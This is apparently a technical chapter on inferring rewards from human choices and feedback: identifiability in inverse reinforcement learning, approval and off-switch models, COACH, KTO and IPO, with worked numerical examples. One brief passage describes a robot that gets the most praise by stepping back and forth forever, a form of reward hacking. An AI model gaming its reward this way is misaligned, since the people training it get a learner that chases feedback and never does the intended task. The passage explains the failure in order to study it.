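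The results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. It identified the more biased answer in 98% of the BRU pairs and 82% of the CogBias pairs. On CogBias, the 21 bias types that it detected with over 85% accuracy all improved by more than 80 percentage points, while the four on which it scored below 55% improved by at most one point. The researchers also relied on some known answers. They used 20 labelled examples of each CogBias type to find the types on which the judge was systematically backwards, then reversed its scores for those types. They also chose k and θ to separate correct from biased answers.

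The experiments show that a capable judge can protect a reward model from predictable mistakes on questions with right answers. The formula acts almost like a switch, so varying β resembles deleting the comparisons that the judge flags, and the experiments do not show whether it works better. They also did not include real raters or matters of taste, where an unusual preference may not be a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

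## Which rewards can be recovered when the choice model is right

Even an observer who watched a commuter for an unlimited number of mornings, and knew both β and the exact choice rule, couldn't recover the whole reward function. They could still recover more of it than if the commuter never made a mistake. A perfect chooser who values the motorway, main road and river road at (2, 1, 0) behaves exactly like one who values them at (2, 1.9, 0), but a softmax chooser would take the main road more often with the second set of values.

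| Values | Perfect chooser | Softmax chooser, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.490, 0.444, 0.066 |

The second commuter often takes the main road because they value it only slightly less than their preferred road. Error rates therefore measure strength of preference. The logarithm of 0.490 / 0.444 is about 0.1, which is the difference in value between the two roads.

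This information becomes scarcer as people choose more reliably. If a commuter with values of (2, 1, 0) had a β of 10, the observer would wait about sixty years, on average, for a slip. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) find in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their guarantees for inferred rewards also weaken as the expert's choices become more predictable.

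### One free number for every state

With unlimited data, the observer knows every choice probability and can use them to calculate the differences between the values of actions in the same state. Recovering rewards from these differences is harder, because an action's value includes both the immediate reward and the value of whatever follows.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this mixing hides when people choose by soft action values. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and pick any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces that policy and has v as its soft state value:

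R(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′).

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, and n unknowns remain free. For a driver on a grid of 400 junctions with four directions at each, perfect knowledge of behaviour gives 1,200 independent numbers for finding 1,600 rewards.

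Setting every v(s) to zero gives the log-probability reward from the section on the normaliser.

### Potential shaping

Skalse and Abate prove that only two kinds of change to the reward function are impossible to detect from a softmax chooser's behaviour.

One of them is potential shaping. It attaches a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

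Each step's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state the person enters and decreases by the potential of the state they leave. Suppose the main road has two legs, with rewards of −0.8 and 2, ignoring the level crossing for now. If being halfway along the main road has a potential of 10, and being at home or at work has a potential of 0, then with γ = 0.9 the first leg's reward rises by 9 and the second's falls by 10.

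| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Home to halfway | −0.8 | 8.2 |
| Halfway to work | 2 | −8 |
| Discounted total | 1 | 1 |

The original commuter mildly dislikes getting onto the main road and enjoys the rest of it. The commuter with the shaped reward loves getting onto the main road and hates the rest. Both value the main road at 1 when they leave home, so they choose it equally often.

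The cancellation works for any potential function Φ that is zero wherever the task ends. Along a path, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, at the same discount, so only −Φ(start) remains. This shifts the values of all actions in the starting state by the same amount, which leaves the softmax choice probabilities unchanged.

### Redistribution over next states

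The other hidden change arises when the reward depends on what happens after the action. A softmax chooser weighs the average, so any change that preserves the average for each action leaves the choice probabilities alone. Skalse and Abate call this S′-redistribution. Two reward functions differ by it when

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₂(s, a, s′) for every state s and action a.

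The commuter's level crossing is open four mornings in five. A reward of −0.8 for the first leg, whether the crossing is open or closed, fits their behaviour. So does a reward of −2.8 when it is open and 7.2 when it is closed, because the average is also −0.8 (0.8 × (−2.8) + 0.2 × 7.2). The second set of rewards describes a commuter who likes watching trains. The observer sometimes sees the commuter wait at the barrier, but this doesn't show which rewards are right, because the commuter can't choose whether the barrier is down. Rewards for events that never happen can also take any value.

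### Enough to rank every policy at home

Skalse and Abate prove that the softmax rule over Q* and the maximum causal entropy model, which uses soft action values, both determine the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Although this remaining ambiguity is the same for both models, they can assign different rewards to the same behaviour.

That freedom is harmless for many purposes. A companion theorem shows that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An observer who has found one reward function that fits can therefore tell which of any two ways of driving the commuter would prefer, including ways the commuter never tried. If β is unknown, the observer cannot recover the scale of the reward either, but the scale does not affect the ranking. *Invariance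 in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* recommends judging other kinds of data in the same way, by checking whether the intended use can ignore whatever the data leave undetermined.

Perfect behaviour usually reveals less about the reward than noisy behaviour does. It determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal, which include choosing new state values and adjusting the rewards to match. Suppose the motorway, main road and river road have values of 2, 1 and 0. Always taking the main road is then as good as tossing a coin between the motorway and the river road. If the main road's value is 1.9 instead, always taking it is much better than tossing the coin, yet a perfect chooser takes the motorway in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except one with a single state and two actions, has rewards that share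 the same optimal behaviour but rank policies differently.

Even the set of optimal policies can be recovered only if the perfect chooser takes every optimal action at least sometimes. If two roads are equally good but a driver always takes the same one, the driver's choices don't show that the other is just as good.

### When the roads or the discounting change

Rewards are often inferred for use outside the environment where the data came from, rather than to rank policies within it. Economists, for example, estimate preferences largely to predict what people will do after the rules change. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial trades, whose effect depends on why investors trade as well as on how they trade now.

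The guarantee fails here because both hidden changes depend on the details of the original environment. Suppose the railway adds trains, so the crossing is open only one morning in five. As in the first section, the rest of the trip is worth 3 if the crossing is open and −2 if it is closed, so it now averages −1. The main road's true action value drops from 1 to −0.8 − 0.9 = −1.7. Under the train-watcher's reward, the first leg averages 0.2 × (−2.8) + 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.2, and the main road is worth 4.3. A navigation system using that reward would send the commuter to the crossing every morning, though it is usually closed, even though the reward fitted their past behaviour perfectly.

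Changing the discount factor does similar damage if the reward has been shaped. If the system plans with γ = 0.5, the two-leg main road is worth −0.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 under the original reward, but 8.2 − 0.5 × 8 = 4.2 under the shaped one. A motorway with legs worth 0.2 and 2 comes to 1.2, so the system would now take the motorway under the original reward but the main road under the shaped one.

Skalse and Abate prove that both problems remain even when the change is small. If the transition probabilities differ at all, even in one state, some pairs of rewards that both fit the old behaviour are as far apart as possible in the new environment, where they rank policies in nearly opposite orders. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next.

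In the train-watcher example, let K be the extra reward for a closed barrier over an open one, with the first leg's average reward held at −0.8 when the crossing is open 80% of the time. If the probability of an open crossing changes from 0.8 to p, that average shifts by K × (0.8 − p). A drop from 80% to 79% shifts it by only 0.1 when K is 10, but by 10 when K is 1,000, and by −10 when K is −1,000. The old behaviour does not rule out such extreme values of K.

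Common sense does rule them out, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how far apart any two candidate rewards can be, and let rewards depend only on the state and action, so redistribution does not arise. They prove that, under these conditions, a reward inferred from one expert transfers approximately to environments close enough to the original. This guarantee depends on the limit as well as the data.

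Rewards are harder to recover when people do not discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider someone who gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + t). Joining a gym costs this person 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount non-exponentially does not in general contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the observer models the discounting correctly.

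### Watching in more than one environment

Observing the same preferences at work under different conditions removes much of the ambiguity. Suppose two commuters share a reward function, but one has γ = 0.9 and the other γ = 0.5. Both choose between the main road and the motorway with log-odds of −1 at β = 1. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two roads' rewards on the first and second legs. Then

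d₁ + 0.9 × d₂ = −1 and d₁ + 0.5 × d₂ = −1,

so d₂ = 0 and d₁ = −1. The shaped reward, with differences of 8 and −10, satisfies the first equation but not the second.

Cao and colleagues proved the general version. Each environment yields a family of rewards, one for every choice of v, and the true reward must belong to both families. If the two environments differ enough, in their discounting or in where actions lead, the reward is determined up to an additive constant. Rolland and colleagues gave a computable test for whether they differ enough. The test uses one matrix per environment, with a row for every state-action pair and a column for every state. Each entry is 1 if the row and column have the same state and 0 otherwise, minus γ times the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's state under the row's action. The reward is recoverable up to a constant if and only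 if the matrix formed by placing the two side by side has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

The two commuters above fail this test. Their choices show how the roads compare, but we could add 5 to every first leg and subtract 3 from every second leg without changing those choices, since every route has one of each. Richer environments pass easily. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs with 18 states and five actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. On a grid of 100 squares, changing how often the agent slipped in a random direction from 40% of moves to 20% was enough.

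Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered, however many people the observer watches. Suppose the commuter's actions have no effect on the weather. Their choice of road then cannot reveal whether they prefer rainy days to dry ones, because a bonus for every rainy day would not change any of their decisions. Rolland and colleagues prove that any variable unaffected by anyone's actions prevents full recovery of the reward.

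But most uses don't need full recovery. They also prove that every reward consistent with expert behaviour in two environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow the reward down further. In a grid with random wind, watching four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to plan well under any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552, below the 799 required for full recovery, but the inferred reward still predicted behaviour in a more volatile market. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and new investment) made it fully recoverable, including the constant.

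These theorems assume the choice probabilities are known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that recovering the reward can fail badly when the observer has to estimate them. In their example, the observer watches one expert in each of two environments. One of two states carries a reward, and the experts' actions barely affect which state comes next. Both experts therefore choose almost at random, and a reward function with the sign reversed fits nearly as well as the true one. The environments pass the rank test, but only because of a tiny effect that sampling noise would hide. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, acting on the reversed reward leads to very poor behaviour.

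They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle that measures how different the two environments' blind spots are. Their bound on the loss in a new environment is proportional to 1 / sin²(θ/2), where θ is the angle. This factor is 2 at 90 degrees and about 130 at 10 degrees. In a simulated grid where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds widened the angle, and the inferred rewards transferred better. The other constants are so large that the bound is a poor guide to how much data a real project would need.

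### Choosing where to watch

If variety matters this much, an observer who can choose the environments should choose them carefully. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice of environment. Their program estimates how much each possible change in the reward would change behaviour in each available environment, then requests a demonstration where the effect is large and earlier demonstrations have revealed little. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 unfamiliar environments after 100 demonstrations. Rewards transferred poorly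 between every pair of training environments in the "evenly varied" set, while some pairs in the "unevenly varied" set were much more alike than others.

| How the program chose environments | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Most informative next | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Most of the benefit in the first set came from variety, while careful selection helped considerably in the second. With 100 random mazes to choose from, the selective program needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

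Villin and colleagues also prove that when some features of the reward don't affect choices in any of the available environments, no amount of data from those environments removes the resulting error. Their experts were simulated softmax choosers with a known β, in small environments, so the savings with human demonstrators could be smaller.

Sometimes the observer can watch many people but only in one environment. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pool behaviour from people with different rewards, assuming that each reward combines a few shared components. One person's behaviour can then help estimate another's reward in places the second person never visits. In their experiments, the recovered rewards transferred to new environments with less regret than those recovered by competing methods.

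### What comparisons leave free

As with direct preference optimisation, even unlimited comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave one additive constant undetermined for each prompt. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers can either fix this constant by convention or interpret the rewards only as rankings of answers to the same prompt.

Economists have long used a convention of the first kind, picking a reference action, such as staying at home or buying nothing, and setting its reward in advance. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward function is unique once the reward of one such action is known. Suppose raters prefer answer A to "I don't know" 73% of the time on one prompt, and answer C to "I don't know" 95% of the time on another. With β = 1 and the reward of "I don't know" fixed at 0, A has a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 3.

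The comparison between A and C depends on the assumption that "I don't know" is worth the same on both prompts. If the first prompt asks for the dose of a dangerous drug, "I don't know" might be worth 5 on that prompt, which would make A worth 6.

Knowing the reward of one reference action in every state also removes the freedom to shape rewards in sequences of choices. The formula from Cao and colleagues then becomes n equations for the n unknown values v(s), which have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. If the assumed reference rewards are wrong, the solution still fits all the behaviour in the original environment, and the error can be detected only when the transitions or the discounting change.

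Comparisons can also reveal shaping if raters see fragments of a trip and judge them by summed reward. Shown only the first legs of the main road and the motorway, worth −0.8 and 0.2, a rater with β = 1 prefers the main road 27% of the time. Under the shaped reward, which makes the main road's first leg worth 8.2, they would prefer it more than 99.9% of the time. This does not work with raters who judge by regret, because shaping shifts V* and Q* in each state by the same amount, so their difference and the raters' answers stay the same.

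## Binary feedback: approval, success and one-off labels

When a rater compares two answers, the observer can see what each one was up against. A thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer has no visible rival, but the rater must still be judging it against something, such as the quality they expected. Researchers call this standard the reference point. If the item has value V and the reference point has value c, the softmax rule gives

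P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V − c))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reference point in place of the second option. An item exactly as good as the reference gets approval half the time.

Jeon and colleagues arrive at this formula by treating reward and punishment as a choice between two behaviours. A person who rewards the robot is choosing what it did, and a person who punishes it is choosing what they expected it to do, which the robot may never see. They cite earlier studies in which people rewarded and punished robots according to how well the robots did relative to expectations.

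Suppose a robot's behaviour is worth 2 and β = 1. A person who expected 0 approves with probability 0.88. After some weeks of good service, the person expects 3 and approves of the same behaviour with probability 0.27. An observer who assumes that the reference point is still 0 will mistake the higher expectation for a fall in reward from 2 to −1.

A cruder method skips the choice model and treats each label as a reward of +1 or −1 for the robot to maximise. But if a trainer praises every step towards a goal and says nothing about steps away from it, the robot can get the most praise by stepping back and forth for ever.

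Labels have one advantage over comparisons, which leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt. If a rater holds all answers to the same standard, approval rates of 88% for an answer to one prompt and 27% for an answer to another mean that their rewards differ by 3 units. But if the rater expects more from answers to easy questions, the reference point changes with the prompt, and labels don't determine the constants either.

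### Switching a robot off

The off switch offers a choice between two futures. In Jeon and colleagues' model, the robot either stays where it is for the rest of the task or carries on with its plan, so the reference point is the value of standing still:

P(off) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(stand still) − V(carry on)))).

Suppose the plan is worth −1 to the person and β = 1. They press the switch with probability 0.73 if standing still is worth 0, but with probability only 0.12 if it is worth −3, perhaps because the robot would block a fire exit. An observer who assumed that standing still is always worth 0 would mistake the lower rate of pressing for approval and infer that the plan is worth 2.

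Leaving the robot alone is therefore evidence too, though weak if the person wasn't watching. The formula also assumes that the person knows what the robot is about to do. If someone presses the switch because they fear a crash, but the robot had already planned to avoid it, they would seem to dislike the plan.

Baur and colleagues model stops by looking back over what the robot has already done. Their reference point is the best action available at each step. The model adds up the robot's regret so far, counting older mistakes for less, and the chance of a stop at the next moment is

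1 − exp(−λ × accumulated regret),

where a larger λ describes a less patient person. For example, let λ = 0.5, let each mistake lose a tenth of its weight per step, and let the robot give up 1 unit of value at every step. The person stops it with probability 39% at the first step, 61% at the second if it is still running, and 74% at the third. The timing of a stop therefore carries information that a single yes-or-no label would lose.

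This formula gives zero probability to someone stopping a robot that has made no mistakes. A single accidental press would therefore rule out every reward function under which the robot had behaved perfectly, even if one of them is correct. Exact optimality has the same weakness, and adding a small constant probability of stopping for no reason would remove it.

### Expectations that follow the learner

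Feedback given during training raises a harder problem, because the learner keeps changing and the trainer's expectations may change with it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After each step, participants set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise).

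The researchers programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds it was bad (it walked straight through the green squares), alright (it took a needlessly long way round them) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third round, every dog took the long way round. The first step of that round was the same for everyone, and the table shows the feedback on that step.

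| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the same step that the others tended to punish. This is good evidence that the reference point moves, but it is less clear where it moves to. If people expected the dog to keep behaving as it had before, a dog that repeated its alright behaviour should have scored about zero, and a good dog that got worse should have scored lowest. Instead, the alright dog had the lowest mean, although it did not differ significantly from the good one. Perhaps participants expected the dog to have learned something from two rounds of feedback.

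MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage of an action over the learner's present behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where both values assume that the learner continues with its current policy afterwards. Suppose an app picks the commuter's road each morning, and the motorway, main road and river road are worth 2, 1 and 0. If the app has almost always picked the river road, choosing the main road has an advantage of 1. If it has almost always picked the motorway, the same choice has an advantage of −1. Putting these numbers into the softmax rule with β = 1 gives approval probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. An observer who knows the app's habits can calculate the reference point under each candidate reward function, and need not mistake the change for a change in taste.

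The advantage also explains why trainers give less praise as training goes on, although fatigue could explain this too. Once the app always picks the motorway, the motorway's advantage is zero. An earlier method, TAMER, treats each piece of feedback as a measurement of how good the action is, so fading praise lowers its estimate of the action's value. MacGlashan and colleagues found in their work with a robot that this could make TAMER unlearn a behaviour.

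Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback directly to update the policy. It makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after punishment, by an amount proportional to the feedback. They used it to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, while people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so a label could refer to a decision made 6 to 24 steps earlier. COACH assigns each label to the decision a fixed number of steps back and spreads some of the credit over the steps before that.

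MacGlashan and colleagues argue that COACH reaches a local optimum if feedback equals the advantage on average. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can behave sub-optimally with advantage feedback, and also when trainers score actions by their reward or by whether they match the target policy. They proved that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback. Like contrastive preference learning, both versions of COACH produce a policy rather than a reward function.

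### Right, wrong and silent

Some models avoid a moving reference point by assuming that a label answers a fixed question, which is whether the action was the right one. In Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues' *Policy Shaping* (2013), a trainer knows the best action but the label is correct only with probability C. If an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and nothing is known about the other actions, the probability that it is optimal is

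C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8, the probability that an action is optimal is 80% after one net "right" label, 94% after two and 98.5% after three. Each net "right" label adds log(C / (1 − C)), or 1.39, to the log-odds. The full method assumes that every state has exactly one optimal action, so a "wrong" label on one action also makes the others more likely. It then multiplies these probabilities by the ones the learner has worked out from its own experience.

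Because of this simplicity, the labels don't reflect how bad a mistake is. A road worth 1.9 gets as many "wrong" labels as a road worth −50 if the best one is worth 2. The model also has to treat the virtual dog's feedback as noise, because the same step cannot be both right and wrong.

In tests on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger where every action received a correct label, the method beat three alternatives that converted labels into numerical rewards. When only half the actions were labelled and 80% of the labels were correct, it was best in Frogger, but one of the alternatives did better in Pac-Man. The labels came from a program that followed the model exactly, and the method was given the true value of C, so these results provide little evidence about how people label.

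People also leave many actions without a label, and Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, treat that silence as feedback too. If a trainer praises 80% of correct actions, scolds 20% of incorrect ones and otherwise does nothing, silence follows 20% of correct actions and 80% of incorrect ones. Silence is then evidence of a mistake, because it is four times as likely after an incorrect action as after a correct one. If the two rates were swapped, silence would be equally strong evidence that the action was correct.

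The learner therefore has to infer the trainer's habits along with the task. User studies in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, an earlier paper on the same approach, showed that people use a variety of strategies. A learner that interprets silence correctly can learn much faster than one that treats feedback as a number and silence as zero.

### One answer from a language model

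People who use a chatbot will often click a thumbs up or down but seldom compare two answers side by side. Direct preference optimisation cannot use these clicks as they stand, because the unknown term in its formula for the reward, τ × log Z(x), cancels only between two answers to the same prompt. With a single answer y to prompt x, the probability of approval depends on

τ × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ × log Z(x) − c(x),

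where c(x) is the rater's reference point for that prompt. The developer knows neither log Z(x) nor c(x).

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, get rid of both by an assumption about the rater. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that raters judge an answer against all the answers the model might have given, so c(x) is the average reward of the model's own answers. That average includes the same log Z(x):

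c(x) = τ × KL(x) + τ × log Z(x).

KL(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / π_ref) over answers drawn from the trained model. Subtracting c(x) leaves

τ × [log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − KL(x)],

which contains only the two models' probabilities. The reference point is again the learner's current behaviour, as in COACH.

For example, suppose training raises one answer's probability from 10% to 50% and shrinks the others in proportion. The log-ratio for that answer is 1.61 and KL(x) is 0.51, so the answer is 1.10 above the reference point before multiplying by τ. If training instead raises its probability to 100%, the log-ratio and KL(x) are both 2.30, so the answer is at the reference point, as is any answer that the model always gives.

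Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt, which leaves comparisons between those answers unchanged, changes the predicted ratings if the reference point stays fixed. If the reference point is the model's average answer, it moves by the same constant and the ratings stay the same. KTO makes this second assumption about raters, so it can't use their ratings to compare answers across prompts.

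Calculating KL(x) properly would require generating many answers to every prompt. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. Every prompt in the batch shares this result, so the cancellation is exact only if their true reference points are alike. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit the estimate is biased, but point out that a rater's sense of what is normal would also be biased towards answers they have rated recently.

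### How KTO uses the labels

KTO maximises the average probability of the observed labels, rather than their average log-probability as maximum likelihood would. Optional weights make approvals or disapprovals count for more. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that, for a simple two-way classifier, the method reduces to a variant of logistic regression.

The difference matters most for surprising labels. Suppose a rater approved an answer that the model scores 5 units below the reference point, with the multiplier set to 1. The gradient raising the answer's score is 0.99 under maximum likelihood and 0.007 under KTO, so KTO nearly ignores the label. This helps if the label was a mistake, but the model may also fail to learn from the hard cases where it is most wrong.

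In experiments from 2024, KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The largest gain was on a set of school mathematics problems, where a model trained with KTO scored 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for direct preference optimisation. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. Removing the reference point from the full method lowered the score to 49.5%.

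Those results show that the method works, but they are weak evidence about how people approve of things, because nobody in the main experiments gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers took existing comparisons and labelled each preferred answer desirable and each rejected one undesirable, even though a rater who picks the less bad of two answers has not approved of it. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive, and say that people almost certainly judge text differently from the monetary gambles that prospect theory is based on.

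They also offer a theoretical reason for KTO's success. When raters disagree about two answers, the best policy under direct preference optimisation can still make the minority's answer more probable, if the reference model made it much more probable to begin with. With a 60–40 split and τ = 0.1, the reference model would have to make the minority's answer about 58 times as probable as the other. Updates under both methods always move probability towards the majority's answer. The theorem compares the best policy under direct preference optimisation with the direction of a KTO update, so it doesn't establish that KTO reaches a better policy.

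### Saying what the label is about

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to language models that do not write one token at a time. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object that KTO's labels rest on an unknown mixture of criteria. For instance, the most upvoted comment is the funniest one on some internet forums but tends to be the most correct one on a mathematics forum.

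Their remedy is to attach a criterion to each label, such as "clarity: yes" or "avoids repetition: no". They used a language model to extract the criteria and verdicts from reviews that more than 7,000 people had written about roughly 40,000 pairs of answers. To limit errors, they kept only criteria that all the reviewers of an answer had mentioned in some form, which cut 1.2 million labels to about 100,000. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict agreed with the extracted label 88.9% of the time.

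Reward models trained on these labels outperformed Bradley–Terry models trained on the same prompts and answers, and one reached 81.4% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can pick the correct answer from two. These results are encouraging for binary labels, but the yes-or-no format may not be what produced them. Each label came from a paragraph of explanation, which holds far more information than a click, and the reviewers saw two answers. Naming the criterion also doesn't fully specify the reference point, because two people can agree that clarity matters but disagree about how clear an answer needs to be.

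Labels of success, such as whether a program passes its tests, have a steadier reference point, because whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on how good the previous attempt was. But their errors are of a different kind. Wang and colleagues note that an automatic checker may reject "180 minutes" because the reference answer is "3 hours". That error is unrelated to how good the answer is, so a softmax rule with a lower β would describe it badly.

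### Labels that always agree

All these models can run into trouble when the labels are unanimous. Suppose raters compare answers A and B n times and choose A k times. If d is the value of A minus the value of B, the log-likelihood is

k × log P + (n − k) × log(1 − P), with P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)).

Its derivative with respect to d is β × (k − n × P), which is zero when P = k/n. The best-fitting gap is therefore

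d = (1/β) × log(k / (n − k)).

With β = 1, the best-fitting gap d is 1.39 if 8 of 10 raters choose A and 2.20 if 9 do. If all 10 choose A, the derivative is β × n × (1 − P), which is positive for every finite d. A larger gap therefore always fits better, and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Similarly, if everyone approves of an item, its best-fitting value is infinitely far above the reference point.

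Error rates show how strong a preference is, but unanimous labels contain no errors. Most datasets for language models have only one label per pair, so the labels for each pair are always unanimous. If a rater chooses A with probability 0.8, the chance that they choose it every time is 80% with one label, 33% with five and still 11% with ten.

A reward function with few parameters often avoids the problem, because labels on different pairs fit best with different values of the same weights. The fitted weights stay finite unless some set of weights gets every label right. A large neural network usually has such a set.

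KTO's objective is even worse for measuring strength. If 60% of raters approve of an answer and the reference point stays fixed, the average probability of the labels is 0.4 + 0.2 × P(approve), which is highest when P(approve) is 1. The best-fitting value is therefore infinite for any answer that most raters approve of, whether the majority is 60% or 99%.

### Identity preference optimisation

An infinite gap does more harm when a developer trains a policy on it. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that it makes the penalty for straying from the reference model ineffective. With a gap of 4.6 and τ = 10, the best policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of only 1.6. With an infinite gap, it never gives B, whatever τ is. Developers therefore lose the penalty's protection where the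 data are thinnest.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that the older method, which trains a separate reward model first, is less affected in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite values that would fit the data best. Direct preference optimisation doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental safeguard.

They trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, both methods in effect maximise the average log-odds that people will prefer the policy's answers, minus the penalty. Raising the probability of a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The name refers to the identity function, which leaves its input, here the probability, unchanged.

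The resulting training rule is simple. Let h be the log of how much training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. For each pair, IPO minimises

(h − 1 / (2τ))².

Direct preference optimisation keeps increasing h, while IPO stops at 1 / (2τ). If people always prefer A to B and the reference model gives each a probability of one half, IPO gives A a probability of 51% when τ = 10, 62% when τ = 1 and 99% when τ = 0.1, while direct preference optimisation gives 100% at all three values. A simulation with three answers and one label for each pair had the same outcome. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work.

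IPO achieves this stability by dropping the softmax model of the rater. With repeated labels, its target still reflects how much raters agree. If a share p of raters prefer A, the best h is (2p − 1) / (2τ), so 80% agreement gives 0.6 times the maximum. With one label per pair, every pair gets the same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a uniform target exaggerates small differences in quality and understates large ones.

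*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the fixed target can also be too small to correct a reference model that strongly favours the rejected answer. With τ = 0.1, IPO raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the reference model made the rejected answer 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one, the trained model will still make it nearly 7 times as probable, even though it fits the label perfectly.

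### Keeping the gap finite

An observer can instead keep the softmax model and add a prior that makes very large gaps improbable, or use label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the chosen answer with a number such as 0.9. With a target of 0.9, the best-fitting gap for a unanimous pair is the one at which P = 0.9, which is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 when β = 1.

Christiano and colleagues used a third approach in their 2017 work on comparing video clips. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so the probability of choosing A becomes 0.9 × P + 0.05. The table gives the best-fitting gap under each approach with β = 1. The prior over the gap is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

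| Labels for A | Plain softmax | With the prior | Smoothing to 0.9 | 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | Infinite | 0.40 | 2.20 | Infinite |
| 10 of 10 | Infinite | 1.63 | 2.20 | Infinite |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| 99 of 100 | 4.60 | 3.14 | 2.11 | Infinite |

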